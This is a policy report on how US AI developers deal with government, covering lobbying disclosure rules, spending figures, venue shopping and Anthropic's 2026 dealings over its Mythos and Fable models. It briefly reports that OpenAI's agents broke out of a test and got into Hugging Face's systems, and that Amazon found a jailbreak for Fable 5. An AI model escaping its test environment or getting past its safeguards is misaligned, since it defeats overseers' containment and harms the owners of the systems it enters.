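# How AI companies engage government on several tracks: lobbying, public events and parallel relations with different agencies

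## Which parts of government matter to AI companies, and what counts as a separate track

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Nvidia, the leading supplier of the chips these models run on, has many of the same dealings with government. All of these companies reach the US government through several channels at once. Their lobbyists contact Congress and federal agencies, and the Lobbying Disclosure Act requires quarterly reports of lobbying spending and the bodies contacted. Executives meet officials in private and appear beside them at public events. Several companies sell models to federal agencies, and several let government testers examine models before release. Companies, executives and investors also put money into elections.

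Each channel has its own staff and legal rules, so a company can work closely with one part of the government while it fights another. As Harris and Cho recount in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, an analysis written for Congress, Anthropic released a model called Mythos 5 to a small group of cybersecurity defenders on 9 June 2026 and said it did so in collaboration with the government. At the time, the company was in two lawsuits over its treatment by the Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the administration also calls the Department of War). Three days after the release, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from accessing the model.

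The AI start-ups had almost no Washington presence in 2023. Anthropic registered to lobby for the first time that year and, as Axios (2023) reported, spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter, when Meta spent $5.1 million. That summer Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum to talk to governments about AI policy, with no plan to lobby. Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026) reports that, according to House lobbying records, 1,672 lobbyists worked on AI at the end of 2022 and more than 6,000 did in 2025. Those lobbyists have many kinds of clients (Axios had already found Coca-Cola and several sports leagues listing AI in 2023), so the count is a poor measure of the developers' own lobbying. A better sign is that OpenAI and Anthropic each set a new high for federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power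 Fighting to Shape the Future of AI Policy* (2026). The Business Times' *How Silicon Valley brought its AI fight to Washington* (2026), a commentary, attributes the change to attitude, saying that for most of a decade the industry sent lobbyists to Washington when a subpoena arrived and otherwise ignored it. Attitude is probably only part of the explanation, because over the same years the government became a customer of these companies and then began to restrict individual models, and they would have needed people in Washington for those reasons alone.

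### Who can decide what

Joseph Hoefer, chief AI officer at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, told the Financial Times in July 2026 that old lobbying methods do not fit AI because it resembles several older industries at once (quoted in PYMNTS, *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC*, 2026). In his comparison, the government controls AI exports as it does semiconductor exports, and agencies buy AI as they buy defence equipment. AI also requires construction, as telecoms and power networks do, and raises questions of liability, as social media platforms did. "No single playbook covers that," he said. Hoefer sells lobbying and has reason to describe Washington as complicated, but the law supports his point because it gives different officials the authority to issue export licences, award contracts and write liability laws.

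A body that can decide a policy question is a venue. The table lists the US venues that matter most to a frontier developer.

| Venue | Power over a developer | What companies want from it | What it wants from them |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House and its offices | Orders to all federal agencies; proposals to Congress | Support for exports and data centres; for several developers, preemption (a federal law or order that displaces state AI laws) | Early government evaluation of models; cooperation with the president's AI agenda |
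| Commerce Department | Export licences for chips and models; testing through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Licences, foreign customers, competent testers | Control over foreign access to the strongest models; knowledge of what they can do |
| Pentagon, including the National Security Agency (NSA) | Contracts and access to classified networks; exclusion of a supplier as a security risk | Contracts, standing, intelligence about attackers | Models for any lawful military or intelligence use |
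| Energy Department | Federal land, national laboratories, nuclear expertise | Electricity, building sites, expert testing | Models and computing power for its laboratories |
| Treasury | Leadership of the committee that reviews foreign investment; sanctions; limits on US investment in Chinese AI | Clearance for foreign investors | Safe sources of capital; warning of risks to banks |
| General Services Administration (GSA) | Government-wide purchasing lists | A place on those lists | Low prices and standard terms |
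| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Investigations and lawsuits over deceptive claims, unfair practices and competition | Restraint and clear guidance | Documents, and truthful claims about products |
| Congress | Statutes, budgets, hearings, subpoenas | Favourable federal rules; money for testing and research | Testimony and technical advice |
| Courts | Rulings on agency action, liability and copyright | Protection against unlawful orders | Compliance |
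| States | Safety laws, data-centre permits, suits by attorneys general | Permits and lighter or more uniform rules | Investment, and disclosure of risks |

The Commerce Department has used the most abrupt of these powers. Its Bureau of Industry and Security licenses exports and can tell a single company, in a private "is-informed" letter, that a product now needs a licence. The bureau sent one to Anthropic in June 2026, and Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, then explained the mechanism on ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*. The licence requirement also covers some users inside the United States, because the department can treat a foreign national's access there as a "deemed export". Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026), and it switched off Mythos 5 and the public version, Fable 5, for every customer. National Law Review's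 *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* adds that nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, where agencies publish their rules. A company in that position has no draft rule to comment on and can turn only to officials it already knows how to reach.

The same bureau decides which foreign buyers may have Nvidia's most advanced chips. Mondaq's *Trading AI* cites estimates that export restrictions cost the company up to $15 billion in sales. In May 2025 the bureau announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Framework, a rule from the previous administration that aimed to require licences for advanced chips worldwide. Companies also look to Commerce for help abroad, through a federal programme that promotes American AI exports. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, argue that the administration should use the programme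 for economic statecraft, not to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway.

Procurement gives the government a different kind of leverage, which depends little on the size of the contracts. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies, including Anthropic. Harris and Cho compare that sum with Anthropic's annualised revenue, which passed $47 billion in May 2026; the contract is worth less than half of one per cent of it. Exclusion can cost a company far more, because some of its other customers also work for the government. When the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk (a formal finding that lets an agency keep a supplier's products out of its contracts and subcontracts), some defence contractors stopped using its models before any court had ruled.

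*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Anthropic's and OpenAI's submissions to the government. Anthropic asked for a cross-agency effort to remove barriers to rapid deployment and warned that developers short of electricity might have to move overseas. Both companies urged federal agencies to build the capacity to assess powerful models quickly and to share classified intelligence about threats. The paper interprets such requests as an offer of voluntary cooperation in return for lighter regulation. That seems fair for the passages on barriers but fits the testing request less well, since a government that can assess models quickly is also better placed to restrict them. PYMNTS reported that Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the Financial Times that the lobbying aims as much to win an industrial policy that supports the companies as to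 deter regulation.

Mondaq's legal article *License To Model* says the government wants to use AI freely for all lawful government purposes and to limit foreign access to the most advanced models. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for evaluating frontier models together with the companies, though the article points out that it is backed by the threat of export controls.

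### When a channel counts as a track

A track is a continuing channel between a company and a part of government, with its own people, purpose and rules. A Pentagon contract is a track because contracting officers and sales staff run it, procurement law governs it, and it lasts for years. Bloomberg Government reported that President Trump hosted a White House dinner on 4 September 2025 for executives from OpenAI, Apple, Microsoft, Meta and other firms. A single dinner is not a track, but it may well be part of one if the same people keep meeting for the same purpose.

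Two government relationships are roughly separate tracks if one can close while the other stays open. In February 2026 Trump told all agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and GSA took the company off its purchasing lists. A federal judge blocked the directive in March, and GSA put the company back. The Pentagon had also excluded Anthropic through its own designations under two statutes, and an appeals court upheld one of those designations in September. By the autumn, civilian agencies could buy Claude, Anthropic's model, through GSA, while the Pentagon could still remove it from its systems.

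These tracks are connected, and an official who closes one to a company may also have influence over another. The February directive affected every agency relationship on the same day. In October 2026 Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official who also sits on the president's "super intelligence" task force, vowed to use export controls against AI companies that do not cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*, although the Commerce Department handles export licences. He ruled out Anthropic's return to the Pentagon in the same interview, as Stan (2026) reports in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*.

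A company can also have several tracks without a plan behind them, so the number of tracks is weak evidence of a coordinated strategy. Such a strategy needs someone inside the company to decide what each track is for and what its people should say, and outsiders can rarely tell whether anyone does. Tracks can develop separately, as when a sales team wins a contract, safety researchers arrange a test and a policy team hires lobbyists. Pralle (2003), in *Venue Shopping, Political Strategy, and Policy Change*, studied Canadian forest campaigners and found their choice of venues more experimental and less calculated than most accounts assume. They picked some venues to suit their organisation's needs and identity, and changed course as their understanding of the problem changed. The finding applies only loosely to corporations with large legal departments.

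### Access and influence

Access is the ability to be heard by an official who can decide something. *Conceptualising the policy engagement of interest groups* (Halpin and Fraussen, 2017) separates it from involvement, which is contact that a group can start whenever it likes. Anthropic's and OpenAI's submissions to public consultations count as involvement, because anyone can respond to one. Halpin and Fraussen explain access as an exchange in which officials admit groups that bring something they need, such as expertise, legitimacy or the capacity to carry out a policy. Frontier developers are in an unusually strong position in this exchange, because they know things about their own models that no agency can find out without their help.

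Influence is a change in a decision that would not have happened without the company's action. *The Question of Interest Group Influence* (Dür and De Bièvre, 2008) defines it as control over political outcomes and warns that a group's lobbying may be only one of several forces pushing the same way. A White House meeting on 10 December 2025 shows how easily access can be mistaken for influence. Technology executives and the lobbyist Bruce Mehlman met Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick there and, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025), "successfully pressed" for more exports of AI chips and tools. The meeting was televised, so the access is clear. Influence is harder to establish because Trump had already signed an order to promote AI exports that July.

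### Choosing among venues

Political scientists call the search for a favourable decision-maker "venue shopping". Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed the idea in a 1993 book on how American policy changes. Authority in the United States is spread over many bodies, so a group that loses in one can try to move the question to another. Baumgartner and Jones give the tobacco settlement as an example in *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*. Mississippi's attorney general developed a new legal theory, others copied it, and the industry ended up paying hundreds of billions of dollars. Thomas Holyoke's *Choosing Battlegrounds* (2003) adds that groups tend to avoid venues where organised opponents are strong. A survey of charter-school advocates in *Shopping in the political arena* (Holyoke, Brown and Henig, 2012) found that agreement with lawmakers mattered, but that most advocates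 went to whichever venue was already working on their issue. Limited resources restricted how many venues they could cover.

In March 2026, AI lobbyists behaved much like those advocates. They had concentrated on the White House for more than a year, and then the administration published a legislative framework that only Congress could enact. They told Bloomberg Government that they would now spend more of their effort on lawmakers (*K Street Shifts AI Lobbying to Where the Power Is Going*, 2026). But Hoefer told the outlet that in a midterm election year, members of Congress have less appetite for sweeping bills and put more weight on oversight and narrower measures.

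The theory doesn't fully fit frontier developers. In *Lobbying Across Venues*, Jourdain, Hug and Varone (2017) traced four policy processes in California and found that business groups were less likely than public interest groups to work across venues. The large AI companies, however, are active in nearly all venues. Money explains some of this, but officials also choose the venue, as when they send a company an export-control letter. Dür and De Bièvre point out that extra venues can even strengthen officials against lobbyists, because an official can cite a commitment made in one venue to refuse a demand in another.

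AI companies can also engage state and foreign governments. States can pass AI safety laws or tighten environmental rules for data centres, and Trump signed an order in December 2025 to obstruct state regulation of AI. In Brussels, the French developer Mistral has presented a 22-point plan for faster AI development in Europe. The technology industry's spending on lobbying there has grown by 55 per cent since 2021, Energy Daily reported, citing figures from two campaign groups.

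## Registered lobbying: what the law counts and what the filings show

The Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA) requires disclosure of lobbying but does not limit it. Almost every figure for AI companies' lobbying spending comes from the quarterly reports they file under the act. The meaning of these figures depends on a few definitions in section 1602 of title 2 of the US Code. The U.S. Senate's *Definitions* reproduces the text, and the Clerk of the House's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) explains how to apply it.

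### Who and what the law covers

A lobbyist is someone who makes more than one lobbying contact for a paying client and, over three months, spends at least 20 per cent of their working time for that client on lobbying activities. These include the contacts themselves and any research or planning meant for use in them. A company whose own employees lobby for it counts as its own client. An executive who works 60 hours a week would therefore have to spend an average of 12 hours a week on lobbying activities to meet the 20 per cent threshold, and few chief executives are likely to do that.

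A lobbying contact is a spoken or written communication to a covered official on a client's behalf. It must concern legislation, a rule, an executive order or another government policy; the running of a federal programme, including contracts and licences; or a nomination that needs Senate confirmation.

In Congress, covered officials include the members and nearly all of their staff. The executive branch list is much shorter, covering the president and vice-president, everyone in the Executive Office of the President, cabinet secretaries and other holders of top political posts, generals and admirals, and political appointees in policy jobs. It generally excludes career members of the Senior Executive Service. A company can therefore talk to the career official who runs a testing programme or buys its software without making a lobbying contact, even if a lot of money is at stake.

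A company with its own lobbyists must register once it spends, or expects to spend, more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. For an outside lobbying firm, the threshold is $3,500 in income from one client. Both have 45 days to register. According to GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure*, an audit by Congress's watchdog, the registration must identify affiliated organisations that contribute more than $5,000 a quarter to the lobbying.

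The quarterly report is due 20 days after the quarter ends. It must name the lobbyists, the chambers of Congress and agencies they contacted, the general issue areas, and the specific issues, with bill numbers where there are any. A company also reports a good-faith estimate of its total lobbying expenses, rounded to the nearest $10,000. The law has no special record-keeping rules. The Clerk of the House and the Secretary of the Senate check the forms, but only the US Attorney for the District of Columbia can enforce the law.

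### Five contacts in one quarter

Suppose that a registered AI company does the following between January and March.

If an AI company's staff lobbyist emails a House committee aide to ask for a change to a bill on chip exports, the company's lobbying report must cover the contact, because the aide is a covered official and the subject is legislation. The report must list the bill, the issue, the House as a body contacted and the lobbyist's name, and include the cost in its spending total.

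If a co-founder telephones the Commerce Secretary to argue for an export licence, the call is a lobbying contact, because the secretary is a covered official and the statute mentions licences. But the co-founder is not a lobbyist if they spend far less than 20 per cent of the quarter on lobbying. The Clerk of the House gives a similar example, in which a defence contractor's chief executive flies to Washington to discuss renewing a contract. The contractor must count the plane ticket, a share of the executive's salary and the time of the assistant who wrote the talking points as lobbying expenses, but it doesn't report the executive's name. The co-founder's company doesn't have to list the Commerce Department either if none of its lobbyists contacted the department, since that part of the form is only for what lobbyists did.

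The same co-founder urges Congress to pass the bill in a speech at a public summit. The statute exempts speeches made available to the public, even if half the audience are covered officials. Making the same case privately to a senator afterwards would count as a lobbying contact.

The law also makes exceptions for testimony, such as a company policy chief's appearance before a Senate committee, for written answers to an official's specific questions, and for comments filed in response to a Federal Register notice. Most of this material is public anyway, so little goes undisclosed because of these exceptions. Preparing it can still count as a lobbying expense if staff intended from the start to reuse the work in meetings.

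Last, the sales team negotiates a contract with the Pentagon. Talks with an under secretary count as lobbying contacts, because the definition includes "the negotiation, award, or administration of a Federal contract", but talks with a career contracting officer do not. Once the company has signed, technical communications that the contract requires are exempt, but an attempt to win the next contract is not.

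Of the five, only the email leaves a clear trace. The phone call may have been the most important contact of the quarter, but it would appear only as a few thousand dollars in the total.

### What companies reported

Anthropic (2026) reported $1.56 million in lobbying spending to the Senate for the first quarter of 2026. Quartz (2026) gives $1.97 million for the company's second quarter, and Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) gives $2.11 million for its third. OpenAI's figures for the same quarters are $1.02 million (from the Revolving Door Project, a group critical of corporate influence), $1.2 million and $1.53 million.

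The earlier figures come from press accounts and trackers, including Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023), Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and the filing summaries of Legis1. The weakest of these figures is OpenAI's 2024 total, which comes from PowerMap (2026), an anonymous website. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* gives the full-year 2025 totals, and Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) gives the larger companies' figures for the second quarter of 2026. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars, and a dash means that these sources give no figure.

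| Period | Anthropic | OpenAI | Nvidia | Meta | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, full year | – | 0.26 or 0.38 | – | – | – | – |
| Q3 2023 | at least 0.05 | – | – | 5.1 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| 2024, full year | – | 1.76 | 0.64 | – | – | – |
| Q1 2025 | 0.36 | 0.56 | – | – | – | – |
| Q3 2025 | 1.01 | 0.92 | – | – | – | – |
| 2025, full year | – | 2.1 (to September) | 4.9 | 26.29 | 13.10 | 9.36 |
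| Q1 2026 | 1.56 | 1.02 | – | 7.1 | 2.9 | – |
| Q2 2026 | 1.97 | 1.20 | about 1.40 | 5.99 | 3.57 | 2.69 |
| Q3 2026 | 2.11 | 1.53 | 2.15 | – | – | – |

Anthropic spent less on lobbying than OpenAI at the start of 2025 and more by the third quarter. Axios connects Anthropic's lobbying push in early 2026 with the Pentagon dispute. The dispute can explain only part of the growth, because Anthropic's quarterly spending had already almost tripled between the first and third quarters of 2025.

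The large technology companies still spend more on lobbying. Meta reported $5.99 million in the second quarter of 2026, nearly twice what Anthropic and OpenAI reported together. But companies report one total for all subjects, and Axios notes that Meta's lobbyists also worked on online child safety and privacy, so the filing doesn't show how much Meta spent on AI. Anthropic's total is a fair measure of its AI lobbying because its whole business is AI. At the annualised revenue Anthropic had reached in May, its second-quarter lobbying cost less than 0.02 per cent of revenue.

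Press accounts disagree on how much OpenAI spent on lobbying. *AI Lobby Expands* puts its 2023 spending at $260,000, while the Financial Times put it at $380,000, according to PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025). The difference is larger for the first half of 2025. The Financial Times put spending for that period at $1.8 million, but OpenAI reported $560,000 for the first quarter and, if PowerMap's nine-month total of $2.1 million is right, about $620,000 for the second, which makes about $1.18 million.

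A later report by the same newspaper supports the lower figure. According to Fakti.bg's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US* (2026), the Financial Times found that OpenAI's $2.22 million in the first half of 2026 was almost double the previous year's amount. That fits $1.18 million but not $1.8 million. Since $1.8 million is close to OpenAI's total for the whole of 2024, someone may have mixed up the periods.

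### Why one total for the third quarter is too high

*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the news division of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026. The companies' filings add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the difference to accounting methods. OpenAI and Anthropic use the Lobbying Disclosure Act's definition of lobbying (Method A on the form), and Nvidia uses one from the tax code.

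The tax definition includes state lobbying and appeals to the public, which the LDA leaves out, but it covers fewer executive-branch officials. This difference in method makes Nvidia's $2.15 million hard to compare with Anthropic's $2.11 million. It cannot explain the missing $1.7 million, because each company's figure already reflects the method it used, and the three figures add up to $5.79 million.

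Double counting is a better explanation. A company's total must include what it pays to outside lobbying firms, and those firms report the same fees as income in their own filings. Adding up all the filings that name a company as client therefore counts the fees twice.

The numbers suggest that this happened. POGO found a 23 per cent rise from the second quarter, which implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million. The companies' own filings for that quarter add up to about $4.6 million. The gap was therefore about $1.5 million then and $1.7 million afterwards, which is consistent with fairly steady payments to outside firms.

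The figures for Nvidia have the same problem. Infobae reports that the company spent $6.04 million in the first nine months of 2026 and that its quarterly spending rose by 53.5 per cent between the second and third quarters. That would leave about $2.5 million for the first quarter. Yet UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026), relaying The Verge, reports that Nvidia's quarterly spending first passed $2 million in the third quarter. The $6.04 million must therefore include something besides Nvidia's own reported expenses, most likely fees that outside firms reported. Infobae's 2025 figure for Nvidia, $6 million compared with $4.9 million in the table, is probably too high for the same reason.

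This is inferred from arithmetic, but $5.79 million is the safer total. The correction does not change the trend, as the filings show a rise of about 27 per cent from the second quarter.

### Two filings up close

Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter, which its lobbyist Anthony Cimino signed on 20 July, covers seven issue areas, from defence to health care. The entry for the computer industry has 25 items, and the one for science and technology repeats them word for word. The items include export controls, energy for data centres, children's online safety, the defence budget, and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). Another item, on Pentagon procurement, includes "Supply Chain Risk and Acceptable Use Policy", the subjects of the company's dispute with the Pentagon. Two of the Senate bills listed, the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense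 Act and the Secure and Accountable Military AI Act, concern military AI.

The descriptions give little detail. For the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act, the filing adds only "matters related to Artificial Intelligence", which a reader could guess from the title. The Clerk of the House asks for enough detail that the public can identify the client's specific issue without any outside knowledge of the bill.

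In the first quarter, Anthropic's lobbyists contacted the House, the Senate and the White House Office. The second-quarter filing adds the Commerce and Treasury departments. Commerce restricted Anthropic's models in June, which may explain why they contacted it, but the filing covers three months and gives no dates, so the contacts could have come before or after the order. The reason for contacting Treasury is less clear, because the filing lists the department beside many technology and defence items without linking it to any particular one.

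Neither filing lists the Defense Department, although Anthropic lobbied on defence procurement in both quarters. The two sides may still have communicated through executives or lawyers, through company staff dealing with career officials, or because an existing contract required it. The LDA would not require Anthropic to list the department for any of these contacts. Anthropic's lobbyists seem to have taken the Pentagon dispute to Congress and the White House.

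OpenAI's lobbyists contacted a different set of agencies. In the third quarter of 2026, according to UA.News, they contacted Congress, the White House, the Commerce and State departments and the Small Business Administration. The Pentagon is not on this list either, although OpenAI has held a Pentagon contract since 2025. OpenAI lobbied on copyright, cybersecurity assessments of frontier models, oversight of AI safety, and antitrust protection for sharing information. Competitors that exchange safety information may want that protection because antitrust law restricts agreements between them.

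Infobae points out that OpenAI's lobbying on cybersecurity assessments came after its agents broke out of a test in July and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident may have sharpened the request, but OpenAI's interest predates it, since the company had already listed cybersecurity in each of the two previous quarters.

Nvidia's third-quarter list of lobbying issues included export controls, competition policy, quantum computing and 6G networks. Anthropic's list had grown to include the Ratepayer Protection Act, a bill to make data-centre developers pay for the electricity their sites need, and President Trump's executive order renaming AI "superintelligence".

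### Outside firms and hires from government

Companies lobby through their own staff and through outside firms, which file separate reports. A company's own report lists only the lobbyists it employs. To find its outside lobbyists, a reader has to search for reports from firms that list the company as a client.

Anthropic had four in-house lobbyists in the third quarter of 2025 and seven by the first quarter of 2026. One of the original four, Jared Powell, had been chief of staff to the Republican representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers, according to Legis1. A filing must include a new lobbyist's senior government posts from the past 20 years, and Anthropic listed three new lobbyists. Cimino had worked for the House Financial Services Committee. Benjamin Merkel had been President Biden's liaison to the Senate after more than a decade with Senator Patty Murray. Justin Maturo had worked at the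 Defense Department and for several House Democrats, most recently until January 2026. Later reports don't have to repeat this information, so the 2026 reports list Powell's name but not his work in Congress.

Anthropic has also used several outside lobbying firms. Congress.wiki, a site that compiles the filings, lists $240,000 over four reports from one of them, Aquia Group. Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid took Anthropic on as a client in December 2025, and Avenue Solutions did so in January 2026.

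Anthropic hired Ballard Partners in March 2026, the month after Trump told agencies to stop using the company's products. The firm's founder, Brian Ballard, has raised money for Trump's campaigns, and Susie Wiles and Pam Bondi both worked there before Trump made them White House chief of staff and attorney general. Merkel and Maturo came from Democratic offices, so Anthropic presumably wanted connections to Trump's circle that they could not provide. Anthropic did not have to name the firm in its filing for that quarter, and did not. The firm has to register and name its own lobbyists, and Anthropic includes the firm's fee in its total without listing it separately.

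OpenAI built up its outside team earlier. *AI Lobby Expands* counts 15 contract lobbyists in 2024, up from three the year before. The 15 included Norm Coleman, a former Republican senator, and Tony Samp of the law firm DLA Piper, who had been a senior policy adviser to Senator Martin Heinrich. ProPublica's *Lobbying by OpenAI OpCo, LLC* lists the bills in the filings for DLA Piper's work, including Heinrich's CREATE AI Act of 2023. OpenAI also paid Miller Strategies in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Revolving Door Project.

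Employers pay former officials for their personal contacts and their knowledge of how an office works. The filings disclose a lobbyist's old and new jobs but do not name the officials the lobbyist later called.

### How many people lobby on AI

Counts of AI lobbyists vary widely. Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI* finds that more than 3,500 people reported lobbying on AI at least once in 2025, up nearly 170 per cent in three years. Sludge counted over 6,000 for the same year. Both figures come from lobbying disclosures, so they probably measure different things. Counting each person once gives a much lower total than counting a lobbyist again for every client.

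The number of organisations lobbying on AI is a little clearer. OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics, found that 774 organisations had lobbyists working on AI in 2025, according to Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying, AI Is Now a Major*. The sharpest rise came in 2023, when the number tripled. Growth may have slowed since. PYMNTS reported that the Financial Times counted more than 500 organisations in the first half of 2025, about the same as a year earlier.

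Software and services companies made up 30 per cent of Public Citizen's total, and the rest came from health care, media, finance, manufacturing, defence and other industries. Truthout describes how established defence contractors have added the word "AI" to descriptions of their long-running work on ships and missile defence, so part of the increase comes from relabelling existing work.

Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* reports that lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025. A filing gives one amount for all its issues, so any such estimate depends on a rule for how much of each fee to count as AI money. Congress.wiki, for instance, divides the amount evenly among the issues listed, which gives a passing mention as much weight as a year-long campaign.

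### What the filings leave out

A filing identifies a bill but not whether the company supports it. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) warns that readers need a company's public statements to know its position. For example, Anthropic and Nvidia both reported lobbying on export controls in the third quarter of 2026. In public, Anthropic has argued for tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China, and Nvidia has argued against them. Adding up their spending would treat the two companies as if they were on the same side.

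The filings cannot show how lobbying money divides between supporters and opponents of regulation, because companies would fill in the form the same way whether they wanted a strict law or none. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". His remark also covered political donations, which the quarterly lobbying reports do not show. It is too sweeping as a description of lobbying, and POGO notes that some of these companies favour more oversight.

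A report also does not name the officials whom lobbyists contacted or describe what the lobbyists asked for. It would look the same whether a company had sent one email to the Commerce Department or held 50 meetings there. The filings reveal even less about executives' own talks with officials, as the co-founder's phone call showed. If a consultant's advice supports the lobbying but the consultant never contacts an official, the client includes the cost in its total but does not name the consultant.

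The filings also don't record results. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* claims that the government rewarded the big spenders, citing federal support for data centres and the decision to let advanced AI chips go to China again. Over roughly the same period, Fakti.bg notes, AI companies tried and failed to persuade Congress to prohibit state regulation of AI. Spending was rising before both the successes and the failure, and nothing in the filings connects it to either.

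## Private meetings and model briefings with the executive branch

Executive-branch outreach is direct contact between a company's leaders or technical staff and officials in the White House, departments and agencies. Some of it legally counts as lobbying, but a founder can offer officials more than a hired lobbyist, who can explain the company's position and pass on requests. A founder can also describe a model that few outsiders have seen, let an agency try it, or promise that the company will change its conduct and make sure that it does. Lobbying filings contain very little about what executives and officials discuss in private, so the public learns about these talks mostly from press reports, company statements and letters that reporters have obtained.

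Pieter Bouwen's *Corporate Lobbying in the European Union* (2002) presents a more specific version of Halpin and Fraussen's idea of access as an exchange. Bouwen calls what companies supply to officials "access goods", and all the goods he describes are kinds of information. Large firms are best at supplying expert knowledge of their own markets and technology. The other goods are information about what a whole sector needs, in one country or across Europe. Institutions need different goods for their work, and each gives the most access to whoever supplies the one it needs.

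A frontier developer has plenty of expert knowledge in Bouwen's sense. It can also offer use of its model and a change in its own behaviour, which are not on Bouwen's list of goods because they are not information. Anthropic offered the Trump administration both between April and June 2026.

### April 2026: a new model and a White House meeting

In April, Anthropic was suing the government for excluding it from federal work while coordinating the release of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, with US security agencies. The model could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into complete attacks without human help. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic first gave it to 12 American technology and financial companies so they could repair their systems before hackers found the flaws. Anthropic then consulted the security agencies and added about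 40 software companies to the programme, which it called Project Glasswing.

Civilian agencies soon asked whether they could use the model too. The Office of Management and Budget, part of the White House, told the agencies by email that it was looking into the matter, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*. Mythos could help the Treasury find weak points in the financial system and the Energy Department find them in the power grid, which those departments are responsible for protecting. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a preview of the White House meeting, reported that parts of the intelligence community and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency were already testing the model by the middle of the month.

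Bouwen's theory fits this well. The agencies that most wanted Mythos were those with something to defend against hackers. The Pentagon could have used the model too, but its dispute with Anthropic was about who decides how the military uses AI, and a more capable model did not settle that.

On 17 April, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. A source familiar with the negotiations told Axios (*Scoop*) that both sides had tried beforehand to keep the Pentagon dispute separate from Anthropic's dealings with other departments. The White House called it an "introductory meeting" and said they had discussed "shared approaches and protocols" for the technology. Anthropic said the meeting covered cybersecurity, safety and America's lead in AI. Neither side announced an agreement. The White House told Bloomberg Law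 that it planned similar talks with other AI companies (*Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access*, 2026).

Mythos, which only Anthropic could offer, was probably the main reason for the meeting, but other things had changed too. In March a judge had blocked Trump's order to stop using Anthropic's products, and the company had hired Ballard Partners, the lobbying firm with ties to Wiles, which may have helped arrange the meeting.

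The talks continued after the meeting. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, described ten weeks of close work with the government on the approach behind Trump's executive order of 2 June. Counting back ten weeks from publication gives 21 April, four days after the meeting. The order asks developers to submit models voluntarily for testing 30 days before general release. Lobbying reportedly cut that period from 90 days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), which does not name the lobbyists. Anthropic had access to officials while they were writing the order, but no public evidence shows which parts of the text it changed, if any.

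### June 2026: from a phone call to a shutdown

Anthropic's relations with the government had begun to worsen again before the next release. That spring the company gave officials a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, that were to receive Mythos, and officials approved it. Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, write that one of these was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China, and that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls even before the new models came out. Showing officials the list had been a way to earn their trust, and Anthropic lost some of that trust by adding to it.

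Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards because it was meant for the public. Two days later Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, was on a scheduled call with White House officials about another subject. He mentioned that Amazon researchers had found a "jailbreak" for Fable 5, a way around its safeguards. The officials sent him to Bessent. He told Bessent about the jailbreak the same day and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's leading models, according to Herrera and Nolan. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic.

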